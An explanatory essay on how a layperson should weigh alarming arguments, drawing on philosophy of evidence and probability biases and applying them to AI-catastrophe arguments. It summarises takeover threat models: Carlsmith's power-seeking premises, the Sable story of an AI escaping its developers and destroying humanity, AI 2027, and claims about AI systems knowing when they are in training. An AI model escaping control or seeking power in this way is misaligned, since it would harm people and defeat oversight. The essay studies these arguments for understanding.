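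If the teacher is certain that the book would soundly persuade her, she already has the reason to believe in the danger that she is trying to avoid, even if she never reads the book or learns what it says. The Encyclopedia warns against deferring to a merely hypothetical future self, who may be reacting to something that never happens. For example, a woman who would believe in a fire if she smelled smoke has no reason to believe in one now. The teacher's case is different because the book already exists, and whether she opens it has no bearing on the danger.

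### Kripke's dogmatist

A person who feels sure that the book is wrong may instead reason that she knows there will be no catastrophe, so any evidence for one must be misleading and she should ignore it. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented a puzzle of this form in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published a version in 1973. The puzzle, known as the dogmatism paradox, seems to imply that anyone who knows something may ignore all later evidence against it.

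The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with an example about a car. A woman knows she left her car in the parking lot. Doug, a reliable colleague, reports seeing a car just like hers being towed. If her car is in the lot, his report is misleading, so she dismisses it. By the same reasoning, she can dismiss a phone call from the towing company and even the sight of her empty parking space.

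Harman replied that new evidence can destroy the knowledge that seemed to justify ignoring it. Suppose she is 99% sure that her car is in the lot, and Doug's report is 50 times more likely if the car isn't there. His report lowers her odds from 99 to 1 to 99 to 50, a probability of about 66%. She no longer knows where her car is, so she no longer knows that Doug's report is misleading. Roy Sorensen added that before Doug spoke, she could know that if he reported a towing, he would be mistaken. But she could never use that knowledge to dismiss his report, because hearing it would take away her reason to think he was mistaken.

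Kripke saw that this reply overlooks a quick-thinking dogmatist, who can avoid hearing the evidence at all. If she never hears it, it can't destroy her knowledge. She could stop Doug before he speaks, just as the teacher could leave the book closed.

The philosopher Bob Beddor argues that this is irrational too. Good's theorem implies that turning down free evidence is irrational, and Beddor adds that nobody can rationally intend to do what they foresee will be irrational. But his argument relies on the theorem, which applies only to free evidence, so it covers Doug's brief report but not a long book.

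Harman's reply also leaves out weak evidence. Someone who knows that a coin is fair may still know it after a run of heads, but she shouldn't ignore the run, because weak evidence can add up. If ten independent pieces of evidence each have a likelihood ratio of 2, together they multiply the odds by 1,024, which turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into roughly even ones. A person who dismissed each piece as weak would never notice the change. Ten arguments for one danger will usually add up to much less, because they tend to rest on the same premises.

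### Knowing that an argument is wrong

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl accepts much of the dogmatist's conclusion. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" if someone has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and can't find a flaw. He mainly argues that a person can sometimes still know that such an argument is misleading.

In simple cases, it is hard to deny that you can know an argument is wrong without being able to refute it. The ancient philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves, and people who can't answer his argument still know that things move. Someone can know that 1 doesn't equal 0 without spotting the division by zero in a trick proof that it does. Fantl also imagines a murderer who learns that another person's fingerprints are on the weapon. He can't explain the fingerprints, but he still knows that he did it because he remembers the killing.

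Fantl extends this to disputed matters such as the safety of vaccines and the existence of God. If clever people are trying to build a case against something a layperson knows, she should expect that one of them could produce an argument she can't fault, so meeting one is no great surprise. She should ask whether it is more likely that her well-supported belief is wrong or that someone has thought of a misleading argument she can't see through. Fantl says the latter happens to him all the time.

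His formal argument uses Bayes' theorem, the formula behind conditionalization. Let M mean that the argument is misleading and AF that it is apparently flawless. Then

P(M | AF) = P(AF | M) × P(M) / P(AF).

If the argument would probably look flawless to her even if it were misleading, P(AF | M) is close to P(AF), and her confidence that it is misleading hardly changes. This applies Alexander's reasoning to a person who begins with knowledge.

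An amateur may have more reason than an expert to dismiss an argument that neither can refute. Suppose both are 99% sure that a claim is false, and neither finds a flaw in an argument for it. Arguments for true claims look flawless to each of them 90% of the time. Arguments for false claims look flawless to the amateur 80% of the time, but to the expert only 5% of the time. After seeing the argument, the amateur is still 98.9% sure that the claim is false, while the expert's confidence falls to about 85%. If knowledge required at least 95% confidence, only the amateur would still know that the claim is false.

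An argument also contains evidence, which may be strong even if the reader can't judge it. To answer this worry, Fantl uses a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A man solves a logic puzzle and then hears that he has taken a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong. He is immune without knowing it, and his reasoning is correct, but Christensen thinks he should still lose most of his confidence. An amateur has a similar reason to distrust her judgement of technical arguments. Fantl concludes that she should set aside their details and count only the fact that they look flawless to her.

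Her own belief must rest on something she is competent to judge, or the same doubt would apply to it. Fantl also warns that people tend to find flaws in arguments they dislike, even sound ones. If a reader would find fault with any frightening book, she learns little about whether this one is right by finding fault with it.

In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), Fantl argues that knowing an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it change one's confidence, just as knowing that a glass contains petrol is a decisive reason not to drink from it. A person who knows that an argument is misleading should therefore disregard it and not engage with it open-mindedly. By open-mindedness he means being willing to lose confidence if the argument turns out to seem flawless.

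### Can an amateur's ignorance protect her?

Fantl's critics have focused on the advantage he gives amateurs. Nathan Ballantyne objects that an amateur should do what an expert would do in her place, so if an expert who found no flaw in an argument would have to lose confidence, the amateur should too. Fantl replies that she can instead presume an expert would find the mistake. But he concedes that if she learns an expert has looked and found none, she may lose her knowledge.

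A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also gives experts a central role. He knows that no contradiction is true, although he can't fault the arguments of Graham Priest, a logician who thinks that some contradictions are. He says he can keep this knowledge because he believes that most expert logicians reject Priest's arguments. If he had no idea what they thought, finding the matter obvious would not be enough. This seems right, and it makes Fantl's defence much weaker where experts disagree.

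The same review adds that ignorance can undermine the amateur's original belief. If she knows of a large body of evidence she can't understand, she has little reason to assume that the part she understands is typical. Fantl discusses a case of Ballantyne's in which someone who has studied economics closely stops for fifteen years, then finds hundreds of articles and books that may bear on a question he thought he had settled. Ballantyne thinks that in many such cases the person should give up his belief. Fantl is more optimistic, but his examples include Holocaust denial and the claim that vaccines cause autism, both of which the evidence overwhelmingly contradicts.

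Ballantyne also doubts that an amateur can trust her feeling that a claim is obvious, because she has not trained that feeling on a fair sample of the evidence. Fantl replies that nobody has to be a moral philosopher to know that some acts are horribly wrong, and that laypeople know plenty of science, such as that chlorophyll makes plants green. But most people have seen cruelty, and botanists agree about chlorophyll. A feeling that AI could never cause a catastrophe has no such support from experience or expert agreement.

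The remaining problem is that people often think they know things when they don't. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares Fantl's advice to an ostrich hiding its head. A person who hears that historians are about to dispute something she knows could change the channel before they begin, as Kripke's dogmatist would.

Fantl answers that a rule can be true even if people misapply it. For example, it is safe to pull the trigger if the gun is empty, even though someone may wrongly think that a gun is empty. This defends the rule, but people need a way to check whether they have knowledge before they apply it, and Fantl admits that his book offers little help with that.

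In a review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Stoutenburg argues that if people know as many disputed things as Fantl thinks, his conclusions are hard to avoid, so anyone who finds them implausible should question whether people really know those things. A reader who has only a credence, or degree of confidence, in a claim doesn't have to choose between dogmatism and scepticism. She can consider the claim unlikely, admit that she doesn't know it to be false, and still decide that she would learn very little from one more argument.

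### Listening without being willing to change

Fantl thinks that someone who knows an argument is misleading should often avoid even closed-minded engagement, meaning discussion in which she won't lose confidence in her view whatever the other person says. The other person may stop listening if she admits that her mind is closed, but she may be deceiving them if she hides it.

McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more hopeful. She imagines a friend who has lost his job, spent months at home on social media, and begun repeating claims from the QAnon conspiracy theory. One can ask how he came to believe them and try to make him feel more secure, without pretending that he might be right. McCormick compares this with helping someone whose fear or anger is misplaced. Directly listing reasons seldom changes such feelings, and not voicing some of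 one's opinions need not be deceptive.

Fantl agrees that some people can do this, but thinks it takes unusual charm. The friend came to share an amazing truth and wants an answer to each point, so he may resent a conversation about his state of mind. He would also be less willing to talk if he knew that the other person would never change her view, so she doesn't tell him.

The teacher's case is easier because she doesn't have to change her friend's mind. She can ask why the book upset him and tell him that she hasn't read it and doesn't trust herself to judge it. She can then learn what frightens him without judging the danger by how afraid he is.

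### Evidence one could easily have

Mona Simion takes nearly the opposite view to Fantl. She holds that people have a duty to form beliefs on available and undefeated evidence, meaning evidence that nothing else they have gives them reason to discount. In *Resistance to evidence and the duty to believe*, she treats resistance as a malfunction in how a person takes in evidence, and in her book *Resistance to Evidence* (2024) she compares it to malfunctions in biological traits.

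According to Saint-Croix's (2025) review of *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion's theory centres on rejecting the common assumption that a person's evidence is something in her head. For Simion, evidence includes facts that a person is in a position to know, provided that they make a claim more probable. A person can therefore fail to respond to evidence that she has never let herself notice. Someone who stops Doug from speaking is still open to criticism, even though she never heard his report.

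On this view, the teacher can't reduce her evidence just by not reading the book. But it isn't clear how much of the book counts as evidence she already has. She could easily learn that informed people are worried, and what reasons they give. She may be unable to know whether a technical premise is true, even after reading about it several times. If she knows that she judges such premises badly, that knowledge may also defeat the support they seem to give her. So Simion's duty applies most strongly to facts the teacher could check in a few minutes, and much less to the details of a long argument.

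### What a frightened reader may dismiss

To use Fantl's permission, the teacher must know that the book's conclusion is false. She can know this about some warnings. If she reads on a website that a comet will destroy the Earth on Friday, she needn't check the calculations, because astronomers around the world would have seen the comet. But people seldom know that a future harm won't happen when informed people disagree about it. Thinking that an AI catastrophe has only a 5% chance of happening isn't the same as knowing that it won't happen.

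Her task is harder still if the author claims only that the risk is too high to ignore. She may be right that the catastrophe will never happen, and the author may also be right that it has a one in twenty chance on present evidence. To dismiss that conclusion as Fantl allows, she would have to know that the risk is lower than the author says, which she can't know just from being confident that people will probably survive.

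Alexander's permission is less demanding, because she needn't know that the conclusion is false. She only needs good reason to think she can't tell sound arguments from unsound ones in this field. That reason applies equally to comforting arguments, so if she won't let the frightening book raise her credence, she can't let a cheerful newspaper column lower it. The content writer who scanned articles for a sentence that would let her stop worrying was ready to trust comforting arguments much more than frightening ones.

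She also needs a prior to keep. Alexander took his beliefs about ancient history from archaeologists, who broadly agree with one another. The teacher has no such consensus to adopt, and it is hard to say where a non-expert's prior should come from. Hers should already reflect that informed people who have studied the danger disagree about whether it is real, so it can't just be whatever probability she had in mind before the friend mentioned the book.

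Alexander overstates his policy when he says he refuses to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person is right, because a person who keeps a prior of 5% admits a one in twenty chance. If the precaution in the earlier example cost 4 units instead of 10, the teacher should take it at that credence without reading the book.

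## Does detail make a risk seem likelier than it is?

A book about a coming catastrophe contains hundreds of details. Each one makes the whole story less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged, yet readers often find a detailed story easier to believe. Suppose the history teacher wonders whether her school will close for a day this winter. "Frost will burst a pipe and the school will close" is less likely than "the school will close", because a strike or a flu outbreak could close it too. But the version with the burst pipe can seem likelier, because the pipe is easy to picture and gives a reason for the closure.

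For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A).

By the conjunction rule, adding a detail to a story makes the story less probable unless the detail is certain to be true whenever the rest is.

### Linda and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate of 31 who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

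Linda sounds more like a feminist than a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman think the students judged how well each description fitted her and reported that as a probability. When they showed 58 other students one argument from the conjunction rule and another from Linda's resemblance to a feminist, 65% found the resemblance argument more convincing. Expertise in the subject didn't help much. When practising physicians ranked the symptoms a patient might have, on average 91% of them rated an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

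Other experiments in the same paper concerned stories about the future. In July 1982, the two psychologists questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The invasion made the break seem more than three times as likely:

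| Event in 1983 | Who judged it | Event alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet break in relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption (cause: sharp price rise) | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowning over 1,000 people in North America (cause: California earthquake) | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

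Length alone doesn't explain the effect. In another problem, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the mistake when the age described a second, unrelated man. The added detail had more effect when it seemed to explain the outcome, as details in a good story do.

### How serious is the mistake?

Some psychologists think the Linda problem exaggerates how badly people reason. In everyday speech "probable" can mean "believable", and students who took it that way were answering a different question. Asking for numbers of people removes much of the ambiguity. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group,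 only 25% did. The error rate fell to 11% when students also had to say how many of the men were over 55.

Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because 56% of another group still chose the feminist bank teller when asked which outcome they would bet on to win $10. But the error depends on circumstances. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found it much less often when they paid people for correct answers, and even less often when people could discuss the problem in groups of two or three. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that they designed their problems to produce errors, so their percentages don't show how common such errors are in ordinary life.

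Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was further off. The first group's 0.14% may have been too low because they hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland, or the second group's 0.47% may have been too high because they found the story too plausible.

If a book describes a route to disaster that the teacher had never considered, she may have good reason to raise her estimate of how likely disaster is overall. But she makes a mistake if she then considers the book's particular story more likely than disaster overall.

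### Lists and imagined outcomes

An author can also make a risk seem likelier by listing the ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If s(H) is how strongly the evidence seems to support one description and s(A) how strongly it seems to support the alternative, then

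judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

People judge death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" to be more probable than death from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. It differs from the Linda error because the added details are joined by "or", so the longer description is no less probable than the shorter one.

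People might take such a list as a hint from the researcher, so the two psychologists ran a test that used a random digit instead. They told people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Suppose the teacher judges that her evidence gives "AI causes a catastrophe" a support of 2 and "it doesn't" a support of 8. Her judged probability of a catastrophe is then 2/10, or 20%. She reads a book that describes several kinds of AI catastrophe, and the support she gives to "AI causes a catastrophe" rises to 3. Her judged probability rises to 3/11, or about 27%, though she may have learned nothing new about how likely any of them is.

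Tversky and Koehler also found that unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability, so the teacher could list ways things might turn out well: companies might learn to control their systems reliably, governments might stop the most dangerous projects, or progress might stall. If that raised the support for the second description from 8 to 12, she would be back at 3/15, or 20%. The aim is to give both outcomes equal attention, and her final figure could still be higher than the one she started with.

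Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without an argument for it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups didn't differ in the season record they predicted.

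In both experiments, some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that the outcome seemed more likely because it came to mind more easily. Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and offered a broader explanation. People temporarily assume that something is true in order to imagine or explain it, and while they do, they notice and interpret evidence in ways that fit it. Imagining a different outcome can reduce the effect.

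In these studies, students spent a few minutes answering questions about a single familiar event. Someone who reads a frightening book assumes its conclusion for much longer, but she also meets reasons and objections, so we can't assume the effect is the same size for her. Experiments on readers of AI arguments are a better guide to how far beliefs move.

### Three detailed arguments about AI

Three well-known arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe use detail in different ways. One is a list of premises, one is a general argument with an illustrative story, and one is a forecast with specific dates, written as fiction.

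Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote the list, as a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith's worry is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so systems with the wrong goals might try to take it. He gave a credence to each of six premises, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold:

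| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
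| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his total estimate of about 5% highly unstable, and in May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10%. The estimate covers only catastrophes that happen in this way, and he says there are other reasons to worry about AI.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (September 2025), begins instead with a general argument that developers train AI systems without being able to choose the systems' goals precisely, and that a system much more capable than humans would defeat them if its goals conflicted with theirs. The middle of the book tells a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its developers and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict that events will go this way.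 They compare the situation to a beginner playing chess against a very strong program, where anyone can predict that the beginner will lose, but not which moves will beat him.

If the comparison is right, the conclusion doesn't depend on the details of the Sable story, so the story's improbability doesn't weaken the conclusion, nor does the story support it. The story shows what the authors have in mind, but Carroll's experiments suggest that it may also make the disaster seem likelier than the general argument alone would. The teacher could reread the opening argument a few days after finishing the story and ask how likely the conclusion seems from that argument alone.

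Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with four co-authors, including Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on epistemic learned helplessness. It is mostly a narrative, with dates and numbers, about a fictional company called OpenBrain over several years of increasingly rapid progress. In one of its two endings, the leading developers slow down and humans survive. In the other, they race ahead and an AI kills almost everyone. A scenario this detailed is unlikely to come true in every particular, and *AI 2027* doesn't claim that it will. But readers may remember it as one likely future, when its probability is spread over a very large number of variations.

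Yudkowsky himself had warned readers about this years earlier in the LessWrong post *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he retells the Polish experiment and suggests counting the details in a favourite futurist's predictions. The count is useful, but it should include only the details that the conclusion needs.

### Multiplying the steps

A list of premises like Carlsmith's can have the opposite effect to a story, because multiplying many probabilities quickly produces a small number. If an argument has six necessary steps, and each has the same probability given the ones before it, the results are as follows:

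| Probability of each step | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 26% |
| 0.6 | 5% |

A reader might call a step "likely" at any of these three values, yet the conclusion is about eleven times as probable at the highest value as at the lowest. Carlsmith's 5% corresponds to an average probability of about 0.61 per step, and 10% corresponds to about 0.68, so a small increase in the probability of every premise would double his final estimate.

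Yudkowsky thinks that people who reason in this way usually get numbers that are far too low, and he calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a page on LessWrong, illustrates his case with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

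A low estimate in 2015 may still have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver's likely mistake was to keep the later stages at 50%. A candidate who has passed four hard tests is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chances in the next test should be higher.

The same thing happens whenever one unknown fact affects several steps. Suppose AI is either hard or easy to control, and the teacher thinks each equally likely. If it is hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Any step considered by itself then has a 60% chance, and multiplying 0.6 six times gives 5%. But the right answer is

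½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶ ≈ 27%.

She would also get this answer by multiplying, if she used the right numbers. Once the first step has happened, control is probably hard, so the chance of the second is 75%. The remaining steps have chances of about 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%. Yudkowsky argues that people seldom raise their estimates this much when they only imagine that the earlier steps have happened.

He also identifies other causes of low totals. People avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and someone who assigns 0.8 to each of six steps when the evidence supports 0.9 reduces the total from 53% to 26%. A sceptic can reduce it further by dividing the argument into more steps. People also treat stages that can be bypassed as necessary. Trump never had to face a contest at the party convention, Silver's final stage, because he had already won enough delegates.

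Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks Carlsmith's estimate is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he uses a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, with three premises: people will be able to build such systems by 2070, safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use, and the unsafe ones will cause an existential catastrophe. He gives these roughly 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He calls the numbers quick and dirty and suspects they are still too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. He also thinks disaster could happen in ways that don't quite satisfy the three premises.

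### Is the multiplication to blame?

The multiplication itself is correct, though Yudkowsky recommends giving up the method altogether. A commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* points out that the probability of A, B and C all happening is P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B). If the total is wrong, at least one of the numbers is wrong, or some of the steps aren't necessary.

The programmer Jeff Kaufman replied similarly after Yudkowsky criticized his estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, says that his probabilities were conditional and that he saw only one realistic route to revival. He wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the total had been high enough, so he was not looking for a low number. He concedes that imagining a series of surprises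 is hard. His first attempt also had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman thinks the method usually helps, since people who estimate a whole plan at once tend to overlook the obstacles. As evidence, he says businesses that use it to predict how many website visitors will become customers do better than they would by guessing the final figure. But a business can measure each stage with thousands of visitors, while nobody can measure how often AI systems take over once Carlsmith's fourth premise holds. His evidence therefore supports the method in general much better than it supports any particular estimate about AI.

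Carlsmith's estimate avoids the simplest form of the error. His credences are conditional, and his three-premise version also gives about 5%, so the low total doesn't come just from having many steps. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who knows his first answer can easily choose numbers that reproduce it. Soares may also be right that Carlsmith underestimates the later premises, but he can only show this with arguments about AI, not with arithmetic.

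An argument for catastrophe can commit the same fallacy in reverse. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a fictional dialogue in which a pessimist, Doomimir, argues that two dozen things will change once AI systems become too powerful to correct, and that humans can't prepare for all of them on the first attempt. His opponent, Simplicia, asks how he knows he isn't making the mistake he criticizes in others. If humans have a 95% chance of solving each of 24 problems, and the problems are independent, they have a 29% chance of solving them all. For a 90% chance overall, they would need about 99.6% on each, which sounds absurdly confident. She compares his argument to saying that no program could make pleasing pictures because it would have to learn about hands, birds and colour combinations separately. Those problems turned out to be related, and such programs exist.

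So it matters whether the author has divided catastrophe or survival into stages. Soares has argued elsewhere that many routes lead to disaster and that survival needs many things to go right. If so, Carlsmith's way of dividing the question will tend to make the risk look small. But dividing survival into stages will make the risk look large, for the same reasons. A reader can try both methods. If the teacher gets a 5% chance of catastrophe by one and a 30% chance of survival by the other, her numbers contradict each other, and she shouldn't trust either until she finds out why.

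### When the argument may be flawed

A reader also has to allow for the possibility that the whole argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this point about calculations that show a disaster to be extremely unlikely. Such a calculation gives the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. With X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound", the probability a reader needs is

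P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The last term is easy to forget. An unsound argument may still have a true conclusion, so if the argument is unsound, the reader returns to how likely she would have thought the disaster was without the argument.

Suppose a report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million. The reader gives the report a 1% chance of containing a serious error, and in that case she would put the risk at 1%. Her credence should be

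0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error.

Ord and colleagues think such errors are common enough to matter. They estimate from retractions of biomedical papers that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred has a flaw serious enough for retraction, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They say an argument can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. Although the theory of gravity was sound, NASA lost a spacecraft near Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

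Their main example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A reader can't reasonably be that confident, because the chance that somebody has made a mistake is much greater than 10⁻⁴⁰. This doesn't show that the collider was dangerous. If the risk would be tiny even without this safety argument, an estimate that allows for mistakes is tiny too, and a second, independent argument for safety can lower it further.

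The correction lowers alarming estimates in the same way. Suppose the teacher reads a book whose argument, if sound, makes a catastrophe 90% likely. She thinks it has a 30% chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 2%. Her credence should be

0.90 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.284,

or about 28%, although she thinks the argument is probably wrong. That is well above the 10% at which the precaution in the earlier example became worth taking. She would reach 10% even if she gave the argument only about a 9% chance of being sound.

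The result depends on numbers she has to supply herself. If she thinks the argument has a 3% chance of being sound, her credence falls to about 4.6%. She also has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. Carlsmith's 5% already includes his doubts about each premise, so for his argument, "unsound" should mean something else, such as that he left out a route to catastrophe or defined the steps badly. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of such a flaw, and would put the risk at 10% if there were one, ends up at 6%. This kind of correction changes extreme estimates much more than moderate ones.

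### Steps that someone can check

A critic can test a detailed argument premise by premise, which she can't do if an author says only that AI will probably destroy humanity. Carlsmith's table lets her see which premises matter most. If she accepts his other numbers but raises the third and fifth premises from 40% to 60%, the total rises from 5% to nearly 12%. Better evidence would therefore help most on those two premises, which concern how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could stop unsafe ones.

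The table also helps explain the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares's total is about fifteen times Carlsmith's, but only a factor of 1.3 comes from their estimates of the chance that people will be able to build such systems by 2070 (85% and 65%, respectively). Nearly all the rest comes from their disagreement about whether the systems will be safe and what will happen if they aren't, so more evidence that AI is advancing quickly would do little to narrow the gap.

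Other researchers can then study the steps one at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the case into claims that correspond closely to Carlsmith's premises. These include the claims that AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training, that some will develop goals that conflict with human goals, and that those systems will seek power. Evidence for one claim isn't automatically evidence for the next, since a system might know that it is in training without seeking power.

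Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios, too, have good uses, such as stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned against relying on them to judge how likely it is. A scenario with dates can also be tested against events. Early in 2026, *AI 2027* graded its own predictions for 2025. It concluded that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of its other predictions were on track. Nobody could have measured the error in a vaguer forecast. But the graded predictions were about the early part of the story, such as how capable AI systems would become. The steps from capable systems to a catastrophe come later, and success in the early part is only weak evidence for them.

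## What happens to people who engage with the arguments?

Carlsmith and Soares have both worked through the same short list of premises, yet their overall estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of about fifteen. If careful study usually showed whether an argument was sound, people who studied the same one should agree more closely. Researchers have begun to measure how much people change their estimates after engaging with the arguments for this danger. People with firm views hardly changed theirs over two months, but many people new to the subject did so within an evening.

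### Two months of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts in the field. The other eleven were experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in the effective altruism community had recommended them.

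For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant that humanity died out, or collapsed so badly that for at least a million years there were fewer than a million people or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. An AI that took power from a large and prosperous human population would not have counted, although Carlsmith's estimate includes such cases.

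| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median odds fell by a quarter, and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. These shifts are equivalent to seeing a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.75 for the first group and 1.2 for the second, compared with 18 for the positive medical test described earlier. Some of the movement didn't come from the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to the danger after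 OpenAI released GPT-4.

Scott Alexander suggested that people in an earlier forecasting tournament failed to agree because many had barely encountered the arguments about extinction and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. That explanation doesn't fit the 2023 project very well, because its participants worked only on AI, each spent between 25 and 100 hours on it, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

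But the organizers had chosen these people because they disagreed strongly, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. The result shows that someone can understand the case for an AI catastrophe, spend two working weeks on it and still think the catastrophe very unlikely. It doesn't show that most people would react the same way.

The forecasts also date from the spring of 2023, more than two years before *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) appeared in a journal. AI has advanced greatly since then, and either group might give different numbers today.

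### What the two groups still disagreed about

Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed humans at everything else, and how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction. They also disagreed about whether killing every human would be hard even for a very advanced system, and how well society would respond to the danger.

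The two groups' forecasts were much closer for a wider set of harms over a thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the human population, and very low human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these, and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics spread the risk over the whole millennium, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100.

The groups also started from different views of history. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. The sceptics also put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, and said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would persuade them more.

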